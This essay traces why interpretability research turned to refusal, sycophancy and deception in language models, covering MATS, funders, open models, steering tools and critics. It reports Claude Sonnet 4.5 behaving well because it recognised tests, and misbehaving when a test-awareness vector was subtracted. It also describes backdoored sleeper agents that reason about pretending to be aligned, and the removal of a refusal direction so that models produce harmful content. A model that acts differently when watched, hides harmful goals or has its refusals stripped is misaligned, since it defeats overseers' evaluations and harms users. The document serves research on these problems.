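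The team's main example came from Anthropic's alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. When researchers subtracted a test-awareness vector computed from a single pair of prompts, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, said that the field's ambitious reverse engineering had been useless for this problem and that the simple subtraction had worked.

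The same example also shows that finding a direction does not fully explain its effects. The vector might contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind does not think this happened but calls it an important possibility to check. Checking it requires knowing what the vector represents and how later layers respond to it.

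The post defines mechanistic interpretability by method and purpose together. "Mechanistic" means using weights or activations, and "interpretability" means trying to understand or explain behaviour:

| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Uses weights or activations | Mechanistic interpretability | Model internals |
| Uses only inputs and outputs | Black-box interpretability | Standard machine learning |

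On this definition, the same direction can fall into different categories. The claim that one direction mediates refusal is mechanistic interpretability, because it predicts what will happen when researchers remove the direction. Subtracting the vector for test awareness does not count, because the main aim was to control the model. The team widened its scope from work that is both mechanistic and interpretability to work that is either. It said that this was no longer mechanistic interpretability, but that the name was unimportant. According to a footnote, even sparse autoencoders, which much of the community works on, are about representations rather than mechanisms.

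Gao's defence of full understanding followed within days. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that judging research by its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Another, a long-time sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, welcomed the change and called the outcome entirely foreseeable. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argued that the pragmatic and ambitious camps each got something important right and missed something.

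Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, proposed another boundary in a 2026 survey. They require a mechanistic analysis to study a model's internals and to support causal claims through interventions such as ablation, patching or steering. A probe alone does not qualify, but it can become mechanistic once researchers test its direction and use it to intervene. These criteria apply regardless of the intervention's purpose. But elsewhere they say that mechanistic interpretability describes how a model computes its output, which a steering vector alone does not do. They therefore accept steering as a mechanistic method but do not treat a successful intervention as a full explanation.

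The definitions classify three kinds of result roughly as follows:

| Definition | Probe that only reads activations | Direction that changes behaviour | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete path from input to output | No | No | No |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | No | No | Arguably |
| Narrow technical sense | No | Arguably | Yes |
| Barez and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | If the aim is understanding | If the aim is understanding | Yes |
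| Broad technical sense | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What depends on the label

Calling a method mechanistic makes no difference to how well it works. A probe that catches harmful requests is equally useful without the label. Barez and colleagues note that researchers may be unable to change a behaviour reliably even after they have identified its mechanism and confirmed the mechanism's causal role. Studying activations does not make research more rigorous either. Google DeepMind reports that its researchers once expected it to, but found that methods using a model's internals and methods using only text can both lead to wrong conclusions.

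The label does affect what people expect from a result. Someone who reads that researchers have found the mechanism of refusal may assume that researchers can predict which new requests a model will refuse. The refusal direction doesn't justify that assumption, because researchers can't yet say how a model computes the score for an unfamiliar request. Researchers can avoid this misunderstanding, whatever label they use, by stating which of the three questions their study answers.

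Under the strict definitions, there was barely any mechanistic interpretability of refusal, sycophancy or deception by the end of 2024. Many of the field's researchers had instead taken up probing and steering. Under the definition of Barez and colleagues, this work was well under way by 2023, because several teams were already intervening on directions for truth, honesty and sycophancy.

Labels can also influence which earlier research people read. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities that studied language models with similar methods but often missed each other's work because they published in different places. When *Representation Engineering* appeared, Belinkov publicly called it important but complained that it did not engage with a large body of work from the previous five years. Knowing that work would also have helped the safety studies, since Belinkov's review of probing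 had already explained why a successful probe does not show that a model uses the information the probe finds.

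## Training programmes, independent researchers and funders

Much of the work on steering sycophancy and refusal came from people without permanent research jobs. They lived on short-term stipends, paid mostly by philanthropists worried about catastrophic risks from AI, so it is natural to suspect that these funders also chose what the researchers studied. Universities produced most of the early truth probes, and Anthropic trained the sleeper agents and found the features in Claude.

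### How MATS worked

The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, or MATS, brings new researchers, whom it calls scholars, to Berkeley to work under an experienced mentor for about two months. It began with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and was called SERI MATS until 2023. The sycophancy work came from its fourth cohort and much of the refusal work from its fifth. Rocket, Gil and colleagues describe the fourth cohort in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, and Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues describe the fifth in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*.

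| | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 461 | 429 |
| Scholars | 60 | 63 |
| Mentors | 15 | About 20 |
| Research phase | 10 July to 1 September | 8 January to 15 March |
| Optional extension | 18 September to 1 January | 1 April to 19 July |
| Stipend | $40 an hour | $30 an hour |
| Final projects on interpretability | About 20% | 52% |

The two figures in the last row are not quite comparable, because the first counts only mechanistic interpretability.

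MATS first chose mentors, who then chose their own scholars, usually by setting demanding questions and tasks. One summer mentor found no applicant good enough. When choosing mentors, the programme's leaders considered how much the mentors' research might reduce catastrophic risk from AI, whether it might open up a new approach, how experienced the mentors were, and what they would do without the programme. Because MATS had about 60 scholars in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, the leaders worried that backing too much of one kind of research would unintentionally change the whole field.

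Funding limited the size of both cohorts. AI Safety Support, a separate organisation, paid the stipends. Surveyed alumni said they would have attended for an average of $13.50 an hour, and 35% would have attended without a stipend, so the two organisations lowered the stipend for the winter. According to Rocket and colleagues, this made room for about 18 more scholars.

In the summer, about a quarter of scholars had complete control over their research direction, another quarter chose from a list or received an assignment, and the rest were somewhere in between. Halfway through, every scholar had to submit a plan that named the AI risk behind the project and explained how the work would help. Rocket and colleagues report that the summer scholars lost the most marks on those sections. Some may have picked a project first and looked for the safety argument afterwards.

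### From Rimsky to Arditi

The sycophancy and refusal projects are linked by a mentor. The affiliations below are the ones the researchers gave at the time:

| Work | Authors | Programme and mentor | Funders named |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, summer 2023 | Rimsky | MATS, under Evan Hubinger | None |
| *Steering Llama 2*, first version, December 2023 | Rimsky (MATS), Gabrieli (Harvard and MATS), Schulz (Göttingen and MATS), Tong and Hubinger (Anthropic), Turner (Center for Human-Compatible AI) | MATS | None |
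| *Refusal mechanisms*, December 2023 | Arditi, Obeso | SPAR, under Rimsky | None |
| *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, June 2024 | Arditi (independent), Obeso and Paleka (ETH Zürich), Syed (Maryland), Rimsky (Anthropic), Gurnee (MIT), Nanda (no affiliation given) | SPAR under Rimsky, then MATS under Nanda | Long-Term Future Fund, AI Safety Support |

Rimsky published her second sycophancy post a month into the research phase and two more posts before the end of August. Her contrast pairs used questions from the Anthropic paper that Hubinger had co-authored. Its lead author, Ethan Perez, was a new mentor in the same cohort. Her method came from activation addition, which Alex Turner's team had developed. Turner was also mentoring that summer and joined Rimsky's paper. She does not say in the first post who proposed the topic.

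By December Rimsky was herself a mentor in SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research in Berkeley. Arditi and Obeso gave a different kind of reason for studying refusal. They wrote that it was common in chat models, that nobody understood its mechanism, and that recent discussions had identified it as an opportunity for mechanistic interpretability. Rimsky's influence is clearest at the end of their post, where they steered the model much as she had for sycophancy.

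The post appeared in the third week of Neel Nanda's training course for prospective MATS scholars. Nanda admitted 30 people to the remote course, which ran from 20 November to 22 December. For three weeks they watched him do research, learned the main techniques and read papers, including the study of indirect objects. They then spent two weeks on research projects in pairs. Nanda chose ten of them for the research phase, based mainly on those projects, and the successful pairs continued their projects in Berkeley.

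Of the two SPAR researchers, only Arditi went on to MATS, whose web page for the paper by Arditi and colleagues lists Arditi and Aaquib Syed as alumni. Obeso stayed on the project as a collaborator. Six weeks after the research phase ended, the team published a preview, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, in which they thanked Rimsky and Daniel Paleka for conversations and review. By June both were co-authors. Paleka had given a seminar to the summer 2023 cohort.

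Rimsky linked to her raw results and a notebook with her code, and Arditi and Obeso also put their experiments in a notebook. Anyone who could run Llama 2 could repeat the experiments. Many researchers also used the same general tools, such as TransformerLens, a library for inspecting and changing activations. MATS considered offering more help with the library.

Some of the same people were involved in other parts of this research. Monte MacDiarmid co-authored the activation addition paper before he worked on Anthropic's defection probes, and Hubinger led the sleeper-agent study. Andy Zou, who was on the other side of the dispute over credit for the refusal work, mentored in the same winter cohort as Nanda.

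### Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, supported MATS through two organisations, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) and AI Safety Support:

| MATS cohort | Through BERI | Through AI Safety Support |
|---|---|---|
| Second, 2022 | $1,008,127 | – |
| Third, winter 2022–23 | $2,047,268 | $1,538,000 |
| Fourth, summer 2023 | $428,942 | $1,240,840 |
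| Fifth, winter 2023–24 | $2,641,368 | $732,631 |

These grants total about $9.6 million. The largest was for MATS in general rather than one cohort, but Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* dates it to November 2023, shortly before the fifth cohort began.

Open Philanthropy described the purposes of its grants broadly. Its funding for the second cohort was meant to give talented scholars talks, workshops and mentorship in AI alignment and to connect them with researchers in Berkeley. It used nearly the same words for its third-cohort grants to BERI and AI Safety Support. It classified most of the grants under potential risks from advanced AI, including the fourth-cohort grant to BERI, but put the larger fourth-cohort grant to AI Safety Support under building a community of people focused on global catastrophic risks.

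The grant descriptions first mention interpretability by name, alongside alignment and governance, in Open Philanthropy's grants to BERI and AI Safety Support for the winter of 2023–24. Rimsky had already published her sycophancy posts by then. None of the descriptions mentions refusal, sycophancy or deception.

The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, many of them to individuals. In *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's managers reported paying out $12.16 million in 327 grants, an average of about $37,000. They had approved 37.4% of applications. The fund supports many kinds of work, and only some of this money went to interpretability.

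One of its grantees, Logan Smith, received $40,000 every six months for two years. The stated purpose of one of these stipends was to build language-model tools to help alignment researchers by giving feedback and generating text. Smith instead worked on *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the independent counterpart to Anthropic's 2023 paper. Linch, writing for the fund, believes Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported in this area.

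A later grant did name a target, hallucinations. In July 2024 the fund gave Obeso and Javier Ferrando $60,000 for four months, as recorded in Longterm Wiki's *4-months stipend to apply mechanistic interpretability to a real-world application, hallucinations*. But applicants to this fund propose their own projects, so the wording probably reflects what the two researchers wanted to do. The grant also came after the refusal paper had shown that a practical target could attract attention.

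### Universities, the Center for AI Safety and Anthropic

Several of the main results came from outside the training programmes. Collin Burns and most of his co-authors on contrast-consistent search were at the University of California, Berkeley. Inference-time intervention came from a team at Harvard. Marks was at Northeastern University and Tegmark was at MIT.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell are the clearest example of researchers from outside the AI safety community. Azaria worked at Ariel University in Israel, and Mitchell was a long-established professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon. They studied a question close to the one Burns had asked a few months earlier, but a MATS stipend cannot explain their interest in it. Models that confidently state falsehoods are a problem for anyone who uses them, whatever they think about catastrophic risk.

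Some university researchers did have ties to the safety community, though. Burns had written the MMLU benchmark with Dan Hendrycks and Andy Zou, who later worked together on *Representation Engineering*. Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit closely involved in that paper, and mentored MATS scholars in the third and fourth cohorts. The Center's purpose was to reduce risks from AI, so its interest in honesty and power-seeking did not depend on MATS.

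Anthropic could choose its own research targets and pay its own staff. Only Anthropic could look for features inside Claude 3 Sonnet, because it did not release the model's weights. It also benefited from training programmes that others ran. Its employees mentored scholars in them, and Rimsky had joined the company by June 2024.

### Whether the funders chose the targets

Funders had some influence on the choice of research. The size of each MATS cohort depended on how much money the programme raised, and Rocket and colleagues write that the amount depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about the mentors. When MATS decided who could stay for the extension, it also treated an outside grant, typically from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, as evidence of quality, so scholars who wanted to continue had good reason to propose work these funders would like.

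Choosing mentors and scholars for their interest in AI risk may have mattered more. In summer 2023, mentors rated how strongly their scholars wanted good outcomes from AI at 8.9 out of 10 on average. Scholars with this motivation might well choose to study deception or sycophancy without anyone asking them to.

MATS would have been an inefficient way for funders to get interpretability researchers to study lying or refusal in particular, because it also supported work on cooperation between AI systems, provable safety and AI hacking. In summer 2023, about a third of the final projects were evaluations or demonstrations, and a fifth were on mechanistic interpretability. After interpretability came to dominate the winter talks, the organisers planned to reduce its share, which suggests that they had not been aiming for so many interpretability projects.

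Nanda, who mentored the refusal project, told a critic that it was first of all interpretability research, meant to test whether knowledge of a model's internals could help with a real task. He did not present it as a response to what safety funders wanted either. He made no strong claim that refusal was an important safety problem, although he thought reliable refusals would matter for preventing misuse, such as help with biological weapons.

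Funding made more difference to who could do the research than to which behaviours they studied. Of that summer's MATS scholars, 50% said that without the programme they might have done research on their own, and 41% that they might have worked at a technology company; they could choose more than one answer. In the winter, when scholars had to choose one answer, 24% expected that they would have done alignment research without a mentor. Some of this work would probably have happened anyway, but more slowly and with less help. The people and datasets around a scholar explain the choice of a particular behaviour better than the funders do. Rimsky had a mentor who had co-written a paper on sycophancy, and Arditi and Obeso had a mentor who had just shown that steering could change a chat model's behaviour.

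### The limits of acknowledgements

Acknowledgements only partly show where this money came from. In the first version of their paper, Rimsky and colleagues thank the MATS team but name no funder, although Open Philanthropy had put about $1.7 million into that cohort. The refusal team names AI Safety Support, but this does not reveal that Open Philanthropy had given that organisation $732,631 for the same winter programme.

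Acknowledgements also don't show who first suggested a topic, which projects a mentor turned down, or what the researchers would have studied with different funding. They rarely mention company salaries, so Anthropic's part in the work is visible only from the affiliations. Public grant records are also incomplete. In the period that Bergal and colleagues cover, 52 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees, whose grants totalled $1.41 million, asked the fund not to report on them publicly.

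## Whether safety concerns, chat models or steering tools drove the shift

Researchers may have turned to refusal, sycophancy and deception without any push from funders. They may have done so because they worried about AI safety, because they could now download chat models, or because steering was easy to try on almost any behavior. A simpler possibility is that someone had already collected examples of these behaviors.

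### Seven studies compared

The table takes one study from each line of work.

| Study | Date | Model | Base or chat | Method | Source of the data | Stated motive | What the team measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe, Burns and colleagues | December 2022 | Six models, including T5 and GPT-J | No chat models | Probe trained without labels | Ten existing language datasets | Find what models know when people cannot check their answers | Accuracy on yes-or-no questions |
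| Inference-time intervention, Li and colleagues | June 2023 | LLaMA 7B, Alpaca, Vicuna | Both | Difference in means added in selected heads | TruthfulQA | Close the gap between what models represent and what they write | Truthful and informative answers |
| Sycophancy vector, Rimsky | Summer 2023 | Llama 2 7B | Base, then chat | Average difference added or subtracted | Anthropic's sycophancy questions | Understand dishonesty in language models | TruthfulQA answers, sycophantic replies |
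| Honesty direction, Zou and colleagues | October 2023 | Mainly Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna | Chat | Reading and steering with directions | True statements, instructions to be honest or dishonest | Make progress on safety problems through transparency | Detection of dishonesty, TruthfulQA accuracy |
| Refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues | April to June 2024 | 13 open models | Chat | Removing or adding a difference in means | Harmful and harmless instructions | Explain how chat models refuse | Refusals and harmful content |
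| Defection probe, MacDiarmid and colleagues | April 2024 | Anthropic's sleeper agents | Chat, with a backdoor | Difference between two activations | Two short texts, test questions written by Claude | Detect models that hide a harmful goal | Prediction of defection (AUROC) |
| Features in Claude, Templeton and colleagues | May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Chat | Sparse autoencoder | Ordinary text | Learn whether the method works on large models and find safety-relevant features | Texts that activate a feature, effects of clamping |

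The studies shifted from base to chat models over time, which is some evidence that access to chat models mattered. But three of the teams also relied on TruthfulQA, and nearly all of them gave a safety-related reason. The studies are also not independent. Zou and colleagues cite the truth probe, inference-time intervention, activation addition and Rimsky's posts, so something that influenced one early study could have reached later ones indirectly.

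The explanations predict different things:

- If chat models drove the shift, the new work should use them and should begin soon after outsiders could get their weights.
- If steering tools drove it, researchers should have tried the tools on easy targets first and moved to safety-relevant ones once the tools worked.
- If safety concerns drove it, researchers should say so, and they should prefer important behaviours to convenient ones.
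- If datasets drove it, the behaviours should be ones for which somebody had already published examples.

A factor was not necessary for a study done without it, and not sufficient if it existed long before anyone did the work.

### The open models of 2023

Before 2023, university researchers had trouble studying models that follow instructions. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, wrote that academics had no easily accessible model that came close to closed ones such as OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Four releases changed this in less than five months:

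| Model | Released in 2023 | What researchers could get | First use among the seven studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 24 February | Base models, on application, for non-commercial research | Inference-time intervention, June |
| Alpaca | 13 March | Training recipe and 52,000 examples, with weights planned for later | Inference-time intervention, June |
| Vicuna | 30 March | Code and weights of a chat model, for non-commercial use | Inference-time intervention, June |
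| Llama 2 | 18 July | Base and chat models, for research and commercial use | Sycophancy vectors, by 9 August |

According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company decided on applications for access to the model case by case. It had received more than 100,000 by the time it announced Llama 2 (Meta, 2023). Confino's *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (2023) reported the release the same day.

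Turning LLaMA into a chat model was also cheap. The Alpaca team spent less than $500 generating training examples with text-davinci-003 and less than $100 training the model for three hours. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) put the training cost of its 13-billion-parameter model at about $300.

Researchers who wanted to study refusal needed a model trained to refuse, but cheap chat models did not necessarily have that training. Taori and colleagues wrote that they had not designed adequate safety measures for Alpaca. Meta used adversarial prompts written by its own testers and outside ones to fine-tune Llama 2 Chat, which researchers could download from July 2023 without applying for it case by case.

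The sycophancy work fits this explanation less well. Rimsky's chat-model post came only 22 days after the release of Llama 2, so the release probably determined when she could do the experiment. But she had already found a vector in the base model, which she used in her earlier post even though Meta had released both versions together. In that post, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, she listed chat models as a next step. She took that step in *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, which made the result more relevant. Her reason was Anthropic's report that training on human ratings makes sycophancy more common.

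Instructed lying did require a model that follows instructions. In the study by Campbell and colleagues, only the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat lied reliably. At two bytes per weight, that version takes up 140 gigabytes, too much for a single 80-gigabyte GPU, so the team needed computing power as well as the free weights. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, provided it for the project, which had begun in a training programme called ARENA.

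Truth probes are the clearest exception to the idea that chat models drove the shift. Burns and colleagues tested no chat models, and Azaria and Mitchell started with OPT, a base model, even though the instruction-tuned Alpaca had come out a month earlier.

Access to a chat model was not enough to make researchers look for sycophancy or deception inside it. Anthropic had its own chat-trained models and did not have to wait for anyone to release one. Perez and colleagues measured sycophancy in those models in 2022, yet in October 2023 the company's interpretability researchers were still publishing on a one-layer transformer.

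### Tools older than their targets

The dates of the steering experiments largely fit the explanation that steering tools drove the shift. In March 2023 researchers steered a maze agent, in May they steered GPT-2-XL to write about weddings, and by early August they had applied steering to truthfulness and sycophancy.

Rimsky and colleagues also presented their paper partly as a test of steering. They wrote that activation addition did not work consistently across behaviours, was sensitive to the choice of prompts and had been tried only on GPT-2-XL. Nobody had yet properly tested steering across different models and kinds of behaviour. They chose "alignment-relevant" behaviours for this test, so the experiment served both curiosity about the method and concern about safety.

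Steering's flexibility was a bigger attraction than its low compute needs. The same code worked for any behaviour with two sets of examples, so someone who had steered a model towards weddings could try sycophancy just by changing the texts. Making a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU, while fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two, but this difference is unlikely to have decided what people studied.

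Vector subtraction was much older than the work on refusal, sycophancy and deception. Researchers had subtracted word vectors in 2013, and Zou and colleagues trace the editing of concepts inside image generators back to 2015. If subtraction alone had been enough to prompt the shift, someone could have tried it on lying or flattery years earlier. In 2023, researchers produced new evidence that it could change what a general language model writes, without a separate optimisation for each vector.

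Arditi and Obeso began by looking for a circuit behind refusal. Only later did they turn to removing a direction, the technique that made their work famous, so the technique explains their result but not why they chose to study refusal.

The availability of tools affected the timing of the work most in the case of sparse autoencoders. Anthropic already had the model and the interest in safety, but the team first had to find out whether the method would work on anything larger than a one-layer network.

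### Safety motives before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and public alarm about AI grew over the following months. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, and several of its researchers published *Representation Engineering* in October.

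Alarm about chatbots came too late to explain the first truth probes. Burns and colleagues posted their paper on 7 December 2022, a week after ChatGPT appeared, so they must have done most of the work beforehand. They chose "AI alignment" and "AI safety" as keywords for the conference version. A companion post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, addressed alignment researchers and focused on future models rather than the mistakes of chatbots in the news. It argued that methods without human labels will scale better, and that researchers might one day use them to recover model beliefs that go beyond human knowledge.

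Safety motives go back further still. Anthropic's 2021 and 2022 papers on small transformers opened with the safety problems of language models. Researchers already had this motive when they studied induction heads, so it cannot by itself explain why they later studied lying. Public alarm may have brought more people into the field or made the work feel more pressing. Zou and colleagues described the poor understanding of neural networks as an increasingly urgent problem, citing the use of language models in healthcare, education and social life.

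Stated motives are also weak evidence of what motivated researchers. They usually write a paper's introduction after choosing its topic, and the MATS programme required its scholars to name the AI risk behind their projects. Researchers from outside the safety community could also arrive at the same question, as Azaria and Mitchell did.

The sleeper-agent work, by contrast, depended on the theory of deceptive alignment. Security researchers had long studied backdoors, but the idea of a model that writes on its scratchpad about pretending to be aligned came directly from that theory. Without it, Hubinger's team would have had little reason to build such a model, and MacDiarmid's team would have had none to test its probe on.

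### Two critics from within the field

In 2023, two people who knew the field well added to the pressure from public opinion by arguing that interpretability researchers were working on the wrong things.

Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, began a twelve-part series of forum posts on 9 February with *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (scasper, 2023). He complained that researchers justified their work by the need to find faults in high-stakes systems but studied toy networks doing toy tasks. None of the tasks seemed especially important for safety, and researchers did not explain in their papers how they had picked them. Tasks with simple solutions also gave researchers an unrealistic advantage, because a person could guess the mechanism in advance.

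Casper wanted explanations that researchers could use to predict what a model will do on new inputs, guide edits to its behaviour, or replace it with a simpler program. He accepted that exploratory work was valuable but thought it should not take up most of the field's effort. One reader replied that understanding small mechanisms can help in ways that are hard to predict, and that toy problems have often led to useful theories elsewhere in science.

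Casper also argued that finding deceptive alignment is technically very similar to finding a trojan, another name for a backdoor. In a podcast on 2 May, Filan (2023) interviewed him about a benchmark that tests whether interpretability tools can find trojans. Anthropic tested its defection probe in a related way a year later, although the probe came directly from Hubinger's research on sleeper agents.

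On 17 August, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) wrote in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that detecting deception was generally the main motivation for interpretability, but that such detection was "out of reach". He saw no way that knowing how GPT-2 picks an indirect object would help, and he thought people had studied induction heads because they were easy to study. He cited Hubinger's eight-level scale of interpretability, on which only the top two levels would help against deception, and thought the field had reached level two.

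Segerie counted sycophancy among the dangerous properties that belong to a model's overall behaviour rather than to any single feature. A feature that responds to pictures of guns, for example, may only help a model to recognise guns. He expected that if a company discovered deception in a model, it would more likely do so through ordinary prompting than through interpretability. He found the maze experiments promising but was not sure that steering counted as interpretability or did much that prompting could not.

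Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, disagreed strongly, arguing that scientific breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. Segerie later said that "out of reach" was a little too strong and that the sleeper-agent probes had surprised him, but he still thought auditing models for deception was much simpler without interpretability.

The order of events limits how much influence these critiques could have had. Segerie's post appeared after Rimsky's first two posts on sycophancy, so it cannot have prompted them. Casper's series began before six of the seven studies in the table, but that alone does not show it influenced them. The strongest link between the critiques and the studies is Neel Nanda. Casper thanked him for comments on the part about mechanistic interpretability, and Segerie thanked him for feedback. Within months of Segerie's post, Nanda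 was supervising the refusal project.

### Refusal as a test of the methods

A reader of the April 2024 preview was disappointed that people worried about catastrophic risk were treating refusal as a safety matter, arguing that a model that does what its user asks is not misaligned. Nanda replied that the refusal project was "not directly safety work" and described it as a test of interpretability methods. That description sounds much like an answer to Casper.

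One sceptic did not think the technique was realistically useful, so its success did not ease his worry that the field's methods and explanations were wrong. Others answered that it at least counted against an extreme streetlight effect, the habit of searching only where it is easiest to look. They argued that success on one of a fairly small number of practically important behaviours is harder to dismiss than finding a feature for Arabic text, when the researcher would have accepted any interpretable feature. The sceptic agreed that this made the results slightly better.

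Some arithmetic shows why the choice of task matters. Suppose a worthless method has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any given task. If a researcher must use one task chosen in advance, the chance of a false success is 5%. If she can try 20 unrelated tasks and publish the best result, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. A behaviour that other people already care about gives her less freedom to choose.

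This problem partly applies to refusal, which mattered to companies and users but was also one of the easiest behaviours to study. Arditi and Obeso kept studying refusal when their circuit search stalled, which counts in their favour. But they changed methods, and a free choice among methods can also produce lucky results. Their tests on 13 models guard against luck better than the topic's importance does.

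Choosing targets for their practical value also has a drawback. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the later move towards measuring progress on safety-relevant tasks. One objection in the discussion of that move is that only work that beats simpler methods will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

Even if the refusal team was mainly testing its methods, the behaviour it studied came from safety concerns. Chat models refuse consistently because developers worry about misuse and teach them to refuse.

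### Ready-made and machine-written examples

The availability of datasets explains some choices that the other factors do not. The final paper by Rimsky and colleagues covers seven behaviours, including a preference for small immediate rewards, which has no obvious connection to sycophancy. Five of the seven came from question sets that Perez and colleagues had published, so the list largely follows what was available.

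Available data also influenced what researchers meant by a concept. Burns and colleagues turned existing tests of language understanding into questions with two possible answers, so "truth" in their study often meant whether a film review was positive or what a news article was about. A set of questions about lies would have tested their idea more directly, but the existing datasets already had correct answers and allowed comparison across ten tasks.

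When a dataset was missing, however, researchers could make their own. Rimsky and colleagues used language models to write the questions for hallucination and refusal, and wrote their open-ended sycophancy questions by hand.

Chat models thus helped in a second way, by generating material for experiments. Even Rimsky's experiment on the base version of Llama 2 depended partly on questions from GPT-4. Zou and colleagues used the Alpaca training examples, which text-davinci-003 had generated, as their default material for studying functions.

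Once GPT-4 and Claude 2 could grade hundreds of long replies, researchers had less reason to prefer tasks with one-word answers. The models' grades can be wrong, but they made experiments with long replies feasible for small teams.

### Which causes were necessary

The ratings below are judgements, because we can't test what would have happened without a factor such as Llama 2. "Necessary" means that the study could hardly have happened in a similar form without the factor. "New tool" covers steering, removal of directions, sparse autoencoders and new kinds of probe.

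| Study | Safety concern | Chat model as subject | New tool | Ready-made data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe | Helpful | Not needed | Helpful | Helpful |
| Inference-time intervention | Helpful | Helpful | Necessary | Helpful |
| Sycophancy vector | Probably necessary | Helpful | Necessary | Helpful |
| Honesty direction | Probably necessary | Necessary | Helpful | Helpful |
| Refusal direction | Helpful | Necessary | Necessary for the result, not for the choice of target | Helpful |
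| Defection probe | Necessary | Helpful | Helpful | Not needed |
| Features in Claude | Helpful | Helpful | Necessary | Not needed |

The two ratings marked "probably necessary" are the least certain, because a company might study sycophancy or dishonesty simply to improve its product. But Rimsky's training programme and the Center for AI Safety both existed because of concerns about AI risk. Without those concerns, Rimsky and the center's researchers would probably have been working on something else.

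A chat model was helpful but not necessary for the defection probe, because Mallen and colleagues had shown that researchers can also train hidden behaviours into base models. The autoencoder used to find features in Claude did not need a chat model either, but the most striking demonstrations did. Showing that clamping a feature made Claude flatter a user, for example, required a model that would otherwise correct the user's false claim.

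No single factor was sufficient in any of the seven studies. The sycophancy vector is the best test because Anthropic had most of what was needed well before anyone made one. By the end of 2022, the company had a safety motive, its own chat models and a large set of sycophancy questions, and subtraction was already an old idea. Yet the first sycophancy vector appeared only in summer 2023, a few months after Turner's team showed that subtracting activations could steer a language model.

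This suggests that a working demonstration of the tool was the last thing needed for sycophancy to become an interpretability target. The comparison is imperfect, since Anthropic's researchers may have had other priorities or done work they did not publish. Rimsky also had a summer to spend on the question, which matters a lot in a small field.

The early results then encouraged more work of the same kind. Nanda reports that the refusal paper inspired research at all the leading AI companies, and that for a time people often cited it when he asked what had drawn them to mechanistic interpretability. Those newcomers could start from a published example of changing a behaviour they recognised, without waiting for a new model or method.
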